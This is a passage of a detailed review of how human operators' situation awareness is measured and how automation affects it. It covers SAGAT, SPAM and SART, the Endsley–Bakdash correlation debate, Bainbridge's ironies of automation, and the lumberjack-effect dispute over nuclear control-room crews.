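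For example, the experimenter might ask whether C or F will leave the sector first. A controller who already knows may need one second, one who knows where to look may need three, and one who has to search may need eight. Operators therefore get credit under SPAM for knowing where to find information. This seems fairer than SAGAT for operators who always have their displays in front of them, but SPAM is a poor test of whether they would have looked without being asked. For instance, a question about D's altitude directs the controller to the aircraft they had neglected and improves their awareness for the rest of the session.

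A fast answer also isn't always a sign of better awareness, because some people answer quickly and carelessly while others check first. An overloaded operator may not accept the question at all, and researchers then lose data when awareness is probably worst.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM across published studies. SAGAT detected differences, for example between displays or training programmes, in 94% of the studies that looked for them, and SPAM did so in 64%. These percentages depend on a generous definition of success, which also affects the paper's results on performance.

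### Asking operators to rate themselves

The situation awareness rating technique (SART), developed by R. M. Taylor, is cheaper and works outside a simulator. After a session, operators rate ten aspects of the experience from 1 to 7. Three ratings concern the demand on their attention (D), such as how complex and changeable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention (S), such as how alert they were and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The other three concern understanding (U), including the quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. Researchers add up each group and calculate:

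SA = U − (D − S)

The formula mixes awareness with workload. A controller with 17 points for understanding, 16 for demand and 18 for supply scores 17 − (16 − 18) = 19, on a scale from −14 to 46. If traffic had been lighter and demand only 8, the score would have been 27, even though the controller understood the situation no better.

Self-ratings also can't reflect what operators don't know they have missed. The controller who hasn't noticed D's descent has no reason to lower any rating, and may give higher ones than a colleague who has noticed it and is worried. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a 2020 comparison by Endsley in which SART scores agreed moderately with SAGAT or SPAM scores in some studies but had no significant relationship with them in most. SART scores tended to rise with confidence and with workload. People may also judge their awareness by the outcome, and rate it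 highly after a session that went well by luck.

Confidence is still worth measuring because operators who are wrong but confident are unlikely to check again. Researchers can identify these operators only by collecting both self-ratings and answers they can score.

### Does awareness predict performance?

If these tests measure something important, people who score well should usually do the job better. The National Academies cited 47 studies as evidence of this, all from a 2021 analysis in which Endsley checked whether any measure of SA in a study predicted any measure of performance. Endsley gave a study full marks if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant. Endsley then estimated the strength of the relationship by averaging only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. The averages were 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship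 and 1 means a perfect one.

Endsley selected results because not all awareness is relevant to every task. Knowing about a storm on E's route doesn't help a controller keep A and B apart, so a weak correlation between that knowledge and success at this task would not count against the theory.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley had used the results to decide what was relevant. They re-examined 38 of the 46 papers and found 241 reported correlations, of which Endsley's rule would discard about half. The typical paper had 24 participants, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds (p < 0.10, one-tailed). Papers of that size could not have pulled the average below 0.27, however weak the true relationship was.

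The rule for giving a study full marks is just as lenient, because one significant correlation is enough. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant in one test. The typical paper reported three correlations, which raises the chance of at least one significant result to 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. With ten independent tests, the chance would be 40% even if awareness and performance were unrelated. Endsley's sensitivity figures of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM rely on the same kind of rule. SAGAT's higher figure may therefore partly reflect the number of comparisons in each study, since researchers can analyse every SAGAT question separately.

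When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Bakdash (2021) then searched the literature systematically and found 678 correlations in 77 papers, with an average of 0.26. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, similarly found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance.

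Suppose two operators are picked at random. If measured SA and performance have a correlation of 0.46 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the operator with better measured SA will also perform better about 65% of the time. If the correlation is 0.26, the figure is 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

Bakdash and colleagues are right about the average. Endsley's point about relevance is reasonable, but researchers need to decide which questions matter for which task before they see the results. Few of the correlations come from studies designed to test whether relevant questions predict performance, so we can't tell from the average of 0.26 how well a carefully chosen question would do. The individual correlations in the 2021 meta-analysis could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, which suggests that some SA measures are useful for some tasks and others are useless.

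The average correlation may also be too low or too high. It may be too low because short tests are noisy, and noise weakens correlations. A correlation also assumes a straight-line relationship, whereas Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, report a curved one. The average may be too high because 14 of the papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined mentioned a further 139 correlations without giving usable figures, often describing them only as not significant. Including these would probably have lowered the average.

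Bakdash concludes that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, which is a good reason to measure both when testing a new display. Bakdash also concludes that the major theories may need revision. This is less secure, because Endsley's theory has always allowed for people with good SA performing badly, so it is compatible with a modest correlation between SA and performance. However, if the theory would also be compatible with a correlation of zero, it isn't clear what result could count against it.

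### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

Researchers cannot pause a real flight to ask the pilot questions. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to look for physiological measures, which need no interruption. The hope is that a machine could use them to monitor its operator's awareness and respond when it drops, for example by adding an alert or handing back part of the work.

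Smith and colleagues tested how much such signals reveal about an operator's awareness. Their 31 participants were aged 20 to 38, and seven had flown aircraft before. They performed simplified piloting tasks that NASA designed for non-pilots: they watched dials and warning lights, took over steering when the autopilot failed, retuned radios and moved fuel between tanks. Each participant completed twelve short trials, each followed by a SAGAT-style freeze.

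The participants wore six kinds of sensor. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and infrared sensors measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The other sensors tracked eye movements and pupil size, heartbeat, breathing and the electrical conductance of the skin. The researchers adjusted the SA scores for question difficulty, averaged them over three neighbouring trials to reduce noise, and fitted statistical models to predict them.

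Q², a statistic calculated on data the model had not seen, measured how accurately the model predicted scores. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average score every time.

| SA score | One model using all six sensors | Separate models for each sensor, combined | EEG and eye tracking only, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
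| Level 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Level 3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals contain some information about SA. Models trained on randomly shuffled scores had Q² values below zero, and none of the 50 shuffled versions did as well as the real models. EEG and eye tracking contributed most. But the real models' predictions of total SA were wrong by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.8 for the shuffled models. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for a machine to act on.

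The test was also easier than real use would be, because every participant contributed trials to both the training data and the test data. A model might therefore recognise a person by, for example, their usual pupil size, and predict their usual score without detecting any change in awareness. Beating the shuffled models doesn't rule this out, because shuffling scores between people would remove this clue too. Averaging neighbouring trials makes the problem worse, because a score in the test data can share two of its three trials with a score in the training data. A harder test would be to train the model on some people and use it to follow changes in somebody new.

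### Following an explanation over time

SAGAT records what an operator knows at one moment. To study sense-making, researchers need to follow how the operator forms an explanation and whether they keep or abandon it when they encounter contrary evidence.

In a think-aloud study, operators say what they are thinking as they work. Researchers transcribe the recording and sort the remarks into categories, such as proposing an explanation, doubting it or suggesting a test. Ideally, two people sort the remarks independently so the researchers can check how far they agree. The method misses thoughts that people never put into words, including the instant recognition that experts often rely on, and operators tend to fall silent when they are busiest. Researchers can instead ask operators to comment on a recording afterwards, but by then the operators know how events turned out and may remember doubts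 they never had.

Experimenters can also design a scenario that suggests a plausible but wrong explanation, introduce evidence against it, and time how long the operator takes to express doubt, look for an alternative and abandon the original explanation. Comparing what operators say with what they do is useful, because people sometimes voice a doubt and carry on as before. Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, for example, used both what the trainees said and how they treated the patient.

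Suppose two operators are each watching a water tank in a simulated power plant. The tank is 68% full, the level is falling by 2 percentage points a minute, and the plant will shut down at 40%. Both operators decide that the outlet pipe is leaking, but the real cause is a supply valve that has drifted partly closed. After 4 minutes, they receive a report that the floor under the pipe is dry. The first operator starts checking the supply side and drops the leak explanation at 7 minutes, 3 minutes after the report. The second assumes the report is mistaken and doesn't drop the leak explanation until 13 minutes, which is 9 minutes after the report and 1 minute before shutdown.

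A SAGAT freeze at 6 minutes would not distinguish them, because both could correctly answer that the tank is 56% full (Level 1), is losing more water than it receives (Level 2) and will reach 40% in 8 minutes (Level 3).

Endsley could reply that the experimenter should have asked why the level was falling, which is a legitimate Level 2 question. Asking this would show that neither operator yet knew the cause, but it might not show that one was testing the leak explanation while the other was defending it. A more specific question about the supply valve would give away the answer. Outside the laboratory, researchers may not know what to ask, just as the officers in Kosovo did not.

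A low SAGAT score doesn't necessarily mean poor sense-making either. The first operator might have forgotten the exact water level because they were absorbed in checking the supply side.

Time to abandon an explanation can also mislead, because people score well on it if they give up any explanation at the first awkward fact, as some of Rudolph's trainees did. Experimenters can guard against this by including runs in which the pipe really is leaking and the report of a dry floor is false. A good operator should keep the leak explanation in these runs and abandon it in the others. But people who have met one planted anomaly start to expect another, so each participant can provide only a few useful runs. Researchers then need many participants for a reliable result, and experienced operators are hard to recruit in large numbers.

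## Why does awareness fall when a machine takes over the work?

People who have been supervising a machine often know less about the process than people who run it by hand, although automating part of the work sometimes gives operators more time to understand the rest. When the machine fails, people who have been supervising it are less able to notice the failure and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The National Academies describe two delays, one in detecting that something is wrong and another in understanding it.

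### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge criticised designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. These designers automate everything they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator also has to check that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

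Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made the process swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. The plant probably is faulty, because otherwise nobody would have needed to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

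Knowledge of how the plant works fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Operators also need an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. According to Bainbridge, they kept in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions, rather than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over in a hurry has had no time to build up this knowledge.

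Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. That is too strong, since people in such experiments miss more signals as time passes but still catch many. Her conclusion that monitoring should be left to an alarm is still sensible, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Kaber and Endsley (1997) write in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that the crew that took off from Detroit without setting the flaps had relied on an automatic warning, which did not work.

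Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also be unable to check the computer's decisions. If a plant installed the computer because it can consider more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

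Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. She reports no experiment of her own, and some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as an account of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her argument is persuasive because it assumes little more than that skills fade without practice and that rare events provide hardly any practice. But we can't learn from it how large each effect is, or which one causes a particular failure.

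### Four ways to miss a leak

Suppose a computer keeps a water tank 68% full. Water leaves at 12 litres a second, and the computer opens a supply valve just far enough to replace it. The valve can pass 20 litres a second, so it is 60% open. Then a pipe begins to leak, and each minute the leak grows by half a litre a second.

For 16 minutes the water level does not change, because the computer keeps opening the valve wider. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, slowly at first and then faster. If the tank holds 10,000 litres, a low-level alarm set at 60% sounds about 23 minutes after the leak begins. The plant shuts down at 40%, a little over six minutes later. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed much earlier that they had to keep opening it.

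Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, and thought automatic systems should fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which one engine gradually lost power. The crew did not notice while the autopilot compensated. When it stopped compensating, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

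The tank's operator could miss the leak for several reasons. One is that the valve's position is on the screen but the operator doesn't look at it. The operator's attention may have waned during a long, uneventful watch, which is a failure of vigilance. The operator may also have been complacent, which means checking an automated process less often than its reliability warrants. But missing a failure does not prove complacency. An operator who checks the valve every half hour may miss this leak, yet that may be often enough if such leaks happen once in ten years and other work is urgent.

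Kaber and Endsley attribute complacency to excessive trust in highly reliable machines, and cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered, managed fuel and watched for failures of an automatic engine monitor. After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor's reliability had stayed constant were much worse at catching its failures than people whose monitor's reliability had varied. When watching the engines was their only task, people caught failures efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the people who missed failures had shifted their attention to the other tasks, rather than simply grown tired of watching.

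Another possibility is that the operator looks at the valve and could report that it is 80% open, but doesn't realise what that means. Researchers call this passive processing. An operator who opens the valve by hand has to decide how far, and is likely to wonder why it needs to go further, while one who watches a computer do it can simply accept each change. If running knowledge is the result of one's own decisions, as Bainbridge thought, an operator who makes no decisions will have little of it. She also cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning.

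*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem among programmers who review code written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and choose their own actions and tools. The programmers become detached from the code and have trouble finding and fixing even simple faults. The paper relies partly on programmers' own reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison between people who wrote the code and people who only reviewed it.

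Lost or altered feedback is a separate cause. If the screen shows only the water level and a light marked "automatic", even an attentive operator who thinks hard about every reading has no sign of the leak for 16 minutes. A manual operator gets that information by doing the work, and the designer may not realise that automating the work has removed it.

Finally, the operator may understand that there is a leak, take over, and handle the valve badly. This is a loss of skill rather than awareness, but the two overlap because an operator whose knowledge of the plant has faded will also be worse at interpreting its readings.

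Researchers could tell these mechanisms apart by recording where operators look and then asking them what is happening. If operators stop looking even when they have nothing else to do, and get worse the longer they are on watch, the likely cause is poor vigilance. If they look less when the machine has been reliable and other tasks compete for their attention, complacency is more likely. To isolate passive processing, an experimenter could record the screens while one person controls the tank, then have another person watch the recording. If both looked at the same things and the watcher still understood less, the difference would have to come from watching instead of doing.

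Feedback is easier to test. The experimenter adds the valve's position and recent movement to the screen, keeps the operator's role the same, and sees whether awareness recovers. To test for skill loss, the experimenter tells operators everything about the situation before they take over, so any remaining clumsiness can't be due to poor awareness. Well-practised skills also take much longer than an afternoon to fade, so skill loss is unlikely to explain a decline that appears within one.

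### The navigation experiment

The word "loop" causes some confusion because it is used in different senses. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) explains that research on automated driving often treats drivers as "on the loop" if they watch the road without steering, and as out of the loop only if they stop watching. Engineers use "control loop" for the circuit from sensor to controller to actuator, the part that acts on the process. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that Endsley and Kiris, whose 1995 experiment is a standard reference on the problem, were mainly concerned with a loop of information. They asked whether people who only supervise a decision still know what they need to know.

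Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written for it. The experiment compared five levels of control:

- The person decided alone.
- The system gave advice, and the person decided.
- The system chose, but needed the person's consent to act.
- The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system chose and acted by itself.

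When the expert system failed and people had to decide without it, those who had been working with automation took longer, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness (SA). How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Comprehension (Level 2 SA) declined while perception (Level 1 SA) held up, so people still knew the basic facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant.

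Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, and the pattern of results supports them. If people had stopped watching, they should also have done worse on the basic facts. They didn't, which counts against poor vigilance and the simplest kind of complacency. Loss of skill is also unlikely, because people don't forget how to make such decisions during a short experiment. Lost feedback would be a rival explanation only if the automated conditions gave people less information than the manual one.

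But complacency could also produce this result. A person who trusts the expert system may read every figure but not work out what the figures imply, since the system will do that anyway. That person would have a normal Level 1 score and a low Level 2 score, as in the experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how much people trust the system while keeping their role the same, or pay them to understand the situation and see whether the gap closes.

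The difference between the levels of SA is also weaker evidence than it looks. Questions about basic facts may have been too easy to reveal a loss of perception, and failing to find a difference at Level 1 (perception) doesn't prove there wasn't one. Convincing evidence would need to show that comprehension fell significantly more than perception on questions of similar difficulty.

People may also decide slowly after the failure because they need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, which Bainbridge cites as an observation by Ephrath and Young. Even someone with excellent awareness might therefore be slow at first. A delay caused only by switching should affect the first decision and end soon afterwards, whereas poor comprehension should slow people until they have worked out the situation. The correlation between low awareness and slow decisions fits poor comprehension better,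 but people who lost awareness may also have been slower to switch.

Passive processing is therefore a good explanation of the navigation results, though the experiment did not isolate it. In an experiment that Endsley co-authored four years later, comprehension rose when a computer made the choices, so automating decisions does not always reduce it.

### It depends which part of the task the machine takes

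*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested all ten levels of Endsley's scale of automation. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper is an early report of the same experiment. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

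Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two each included three SAGAT freezes.

Three of the ten levels of automation illustrate the main results. "Comprehension" in the table is the score on Level 2 questions, the only kind on which scores differed significantly between levels of automation.

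| Level of automation | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements | Boxes dealt with in normal running | Comprehension | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | More | Lower | Better |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | More | Lower | Worse |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Fewer | Higher | Worse |

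When the automation was working, students benefited most from help with implementation, the physical work of eliminating boxes, but they recovered better from failures if they still did some of that work themselves. Batch processing, in which students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to eliminate, was among the best arrangements in normal operation but among the worst for recovery. Kaber and Endsley think students paid less attention to what the computer was doing because they were concentrating on the boxes they would deal with next.

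By contrast, students understood the situation better, and reported less workload, when they did not have to choose among the options themselves. This was true even under full automation, where the computer did everything. These students understood the situation better than students working manually, so passive processing does not always outweigh the other factors that affect awareness.

Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload. Generating strategies, choosing among them and monitoring the screen may have left students with too little time to take in the boxes. When the computer made the choice, students regained some of that time. The two experiments are compatible if handing over a decision reduces a person's understanding of it but frees attention for the rest of the situation. Handing it over would then lower comprehension when people already had time to think, and raise it when they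 were overloaded.

Bainbridge had already found hints of this in earlier research. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Bainbridge thought the autopilot handled the problem for them in the first case and freed them to think about it in the second.

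The table also shows that better awareness doesn't guarantee a good takeover. Students using automated decision making understood the boxes better than those using batch processing, yet both groups recovered poorly. The Level 2 questions were about things like which boxes had priority and which were finished. A student could understand the task well enough to answer these correctly and still not notice that the computer had stopped.

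There is little evidence about any one level. Thirty students each had two failure trials, for a total of 60, or six per level if the experimenters divided them evenly. The failures were also so frequent that no one had time to get used to a reliable machine. Students lost the automation for three minutes in every ten, whereas a plant operator may wait years for a serious failure. The experiment therefore tested how the division of work affects people, but not the complacency that develops over a long period without trouble. Judging whether experienced operators have the same losses requires the pooled evidence and studies in realistic settings.

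Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, compared the effects of how much of the task was automated and how long the automation was on. Another 30 people performed a dynamic control task while watching a gauge, at five levels of automation, with the automation on for between 0% and 100% of the time. The level of automation had a substantial effect on awareness, while the share of time had little. The reverse was true for workload and performance on the gauge. Handing control back to people from time to time may therefore do less for their awareness than changing which parts of the task they keep.

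### The automation conundrum

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, summarized several decades of this research as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human supervisors are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully. Endsley considers a system more automated if its automation performs more functions, runs for longer, has more authority or carries out longer sequences of tasks.

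The claim about reliability follows most directly from Bainbridge, because a machine that fails less often gives people less practice and fewer reasons to check it. The claim about the amount of automation is less well supported as a general rule. In Endsley's own experiment with Kaber, comprehension was better under full automation than under manual control, and in Kaber's dissertation the time spent under automation made little difference to awareness. Both studies used short sessions, so they can't rule out a loss that builds up over months, but they show that awareness need not fall with every increase in automation.

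Awareness may also become less steady without falling on average, which is still a problem if the system fails when awareness is low. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, suggests that drivers using an autopilot sometimes know more because they can look around more freely, but at other times become complacent and know less. She cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported more complacency.

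The conundrum applies only when a person still has to take over. If a process can shut itself down safely, nobody needs to step in, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't safely shut itself down. Endsley argues that the old problems remain with AI as long as people have to correct the system's shortcomings.

It also assumes that what the person knows can affect the outcome in the time available. Bainbridge pointed out that some failures in nuclear reactors develop within seconds and without warning. Up-to-date knowledge of the system would not help there, so the response has to be automatic. At the other extreme, an operator who has several minutes can work out what is happening from scratch. The loss of awareness matters most between these extremes, when there is enough time to act but not enough to work out the situation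 from scratch.

Finally, the conundrum concerns the chance of recovering from a failure, not the total number of accidents. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in a million hours and its operators recover from 90 of the failures, leaving 10 accidents. A more reliable machine fails only 20 times in the same period, but its operators are less aware of the process and recover from just 12 failures, leaving 8 accidents. The new machine is safer even though its operators are much worse at taking over. If they recovered from fewer than 10 failures, it would cause more accidents than the old one. If the new machine failed fewer than 10 times, it would cause fewer accidents than the old one even if nobody ever took over successfully, although each accident might be worse.

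## Does the loss appear among expert operators in realistic settings?

A licensed reactor operator has years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room. Expertise might protect operators from losing track of a process, but years of working with reliable automation might make the loss worse. Most of the experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's, used students as participants, so they can't show which of these happens with experts.

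### The lumberjack effect

A higher degree of automation, in which the machine does more of the task or has more authority over it, should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works. When the automation fails, performance should be worse than it would have been with less automation. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Loss of situation awareness (SA) is supposed to explain the worse performance after a failure, because people who have less to do check the process less often, know less about its state and therefore recover badly.

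*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it is right, but do more harm when it is wrong.

The claim contains separate predictions about routine performance, performance after a failure, and SA. An experiment can support one of them and contradict another.

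### Eighteen experiments pooled

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the claim in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by each outcome. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

Suppose an experiment compares degrees of automation 1, 2 and 3, and the SA ranks are 3, 1 and 2, where 3 is the best. Of the three pairs of conditions, SA rises with automation in one (2 to 3) and falls in two (1 to 2 and 1 to 3), so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Tau would be −1 if SA fell at every step and 1 if it rose at every step.

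Onnasch and colleagues gave two conditions different ranks only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. Otherwise the conditions tied. A small experiment in which SA fell from 80% to 70% could therefore count as no change, while a large one in which it fell from 80% to 78% could count as −1. They chose this method because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so tau measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much.

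| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on other tasks while it worked | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Performance on other tasks after it failed | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| SA | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

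The benefit during normal operation is the best-supported result. The published p-value for workload was 0.056, but the t-statistic published with it (1.28 for 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11, so the table uses that figure.

The result for SA is fragile. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that SA fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose. A two-tailed test, which allows for the possibility that automation improves SA, would give a p-value of about 0.10. Leaving out one experiment, unpublished at the time, in which SA fell at every step would also give a p-value of about 0.10.

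The researchers also defined SA broadly, counting both answers to direct questions and mistakes such as following the machine's bad advice or failing to notice that it had missed something. So some of the evidence for lost SA is the same poor performance that lost SA is meant to explain.

Seven of the experiments measured both SA and performance after a failure, and their results mostly fit the idea that performance depends on SA. Both fell in three experiments and neither fell in another three. In the seventh, recovery got worse as automation increased but SA did not change. Seven experiments are too few to establish a causal link, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) still describes lost SA as a theory of why people recover badly.

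Onnasch and colleagues emphasised the boundary between a machine that analyses information and one that also chooses what to do. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. The average tau for those two was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

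### A test with licensed crews

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the claim with experts in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They analysed a 2002 experiment by the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant rather than one task.

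The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out written instructions step by step. Every crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. The scenario had four versions, which differed in which valve failed and what went wrong afterwards, and the experimenters randomly assigned these versions to the conditions.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew had to recognise the problem and close a separate block valve.

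A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief system again. Because a valve was stuck open, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid temperature drop and loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the same fault again.

Response times, task performance and workload did not differ reliably between the conditions. Situation awareness (SA) rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The overall difference in SA between the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05), but the upward trend was clearer (p = 0.01).

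By contrast, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). Both differences were statistically stronger than the overall difference in SA.

The slides also describe an experiment in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, SA or performance after a failure. The statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the system. In another Halden experiment, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Specialists searched the records and found 17 probable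 cases of a crew losing track of events, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected damage to performance was absent.

### Whether the experiment was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study of real operators but thought this one could not refute the lumberjack effect, partly because it was small. If the true difference between two conditions were half the standard deviation of that difference across crews, eight crews would give only a 23% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. The difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the chance to reach 80%.

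In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated a statistical power of 0.94 for the larger analysis and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a serious answer, and Endsley did not address it when she repeated the complaint about sample size in 2024. But power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so a power of 0.94 doesn't rule out smaller effects. A confidence interval would be more useful because it would show how large a loss of performance is consistent with the data.

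The measure of SA is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings from 1 to 6, and researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts about which readings mattered. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator could also give the right ratings from general knowledge of the plant. With SAGAT, operators would instead have had to report the valve's position at a particular moment.

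Endsley added that by the end of a scenario operators may have worked out what they had missed earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen the measure partly to avoid interrupting the work, and had reported that it responded to changes of scenario in another Halden experiment.

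Those reasons suggest the questionnaire measures something, but probably not Level 1 SA. Knowing which readings matter is closer to having the right frame, the explanation that determines what counts as data. More automated procedures may have helped crews know which readings mattered, for instance by directing them to those readings, while leaving them less aware of how the readings were changing. If so, Jamieson and Skraaning's result is real and doesn't contradict the lumberjack claim.

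They also had a fair complaint about double standards, since the 2014 analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of SA. Both sides are selective about the operators' opinions. Wickens and colleagues point out that the ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty support the lumberjack effect, and accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of discounting evidence that doesn't suit them. Jamieson and Skraaning say that unfamiliar automation or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings. That is possible, but the crews may instead have found the automated conditions harder and compensated with extra effort. Equal performance is consistent with both explanations, so the ratings are a reason to test crews under heavier load, not evidence that their performance fell.

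Endsley also argued that the difference was doubtful because the confidence intervals for SA in the four conditions overlapped. She was wrong, because every crew worked in every condition, so the relevant differences are those within crews. Suppose three crews score 50, 70 and 90 in one condition and 55, 75 and 95 in another. The two sets of scores overlap almost completely, but every crew scores 5 points higher in the second condition.

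Her point about surprise is better. All four scenarios included a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews may have been expecting another. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews hadn't simply learned the answer. Some never found the block valve solution, and others found it in one scenario but were slow to apply it in the next. The task therefore stayed difficult, but crews could still have been watching the valves more closely than they would in an ordinary plant. Random ordering prevents this from systematically favouring one condition, but it doesn't make the later stuck valves surprising, and with only eight crews it can leave an imbalance between conditions.

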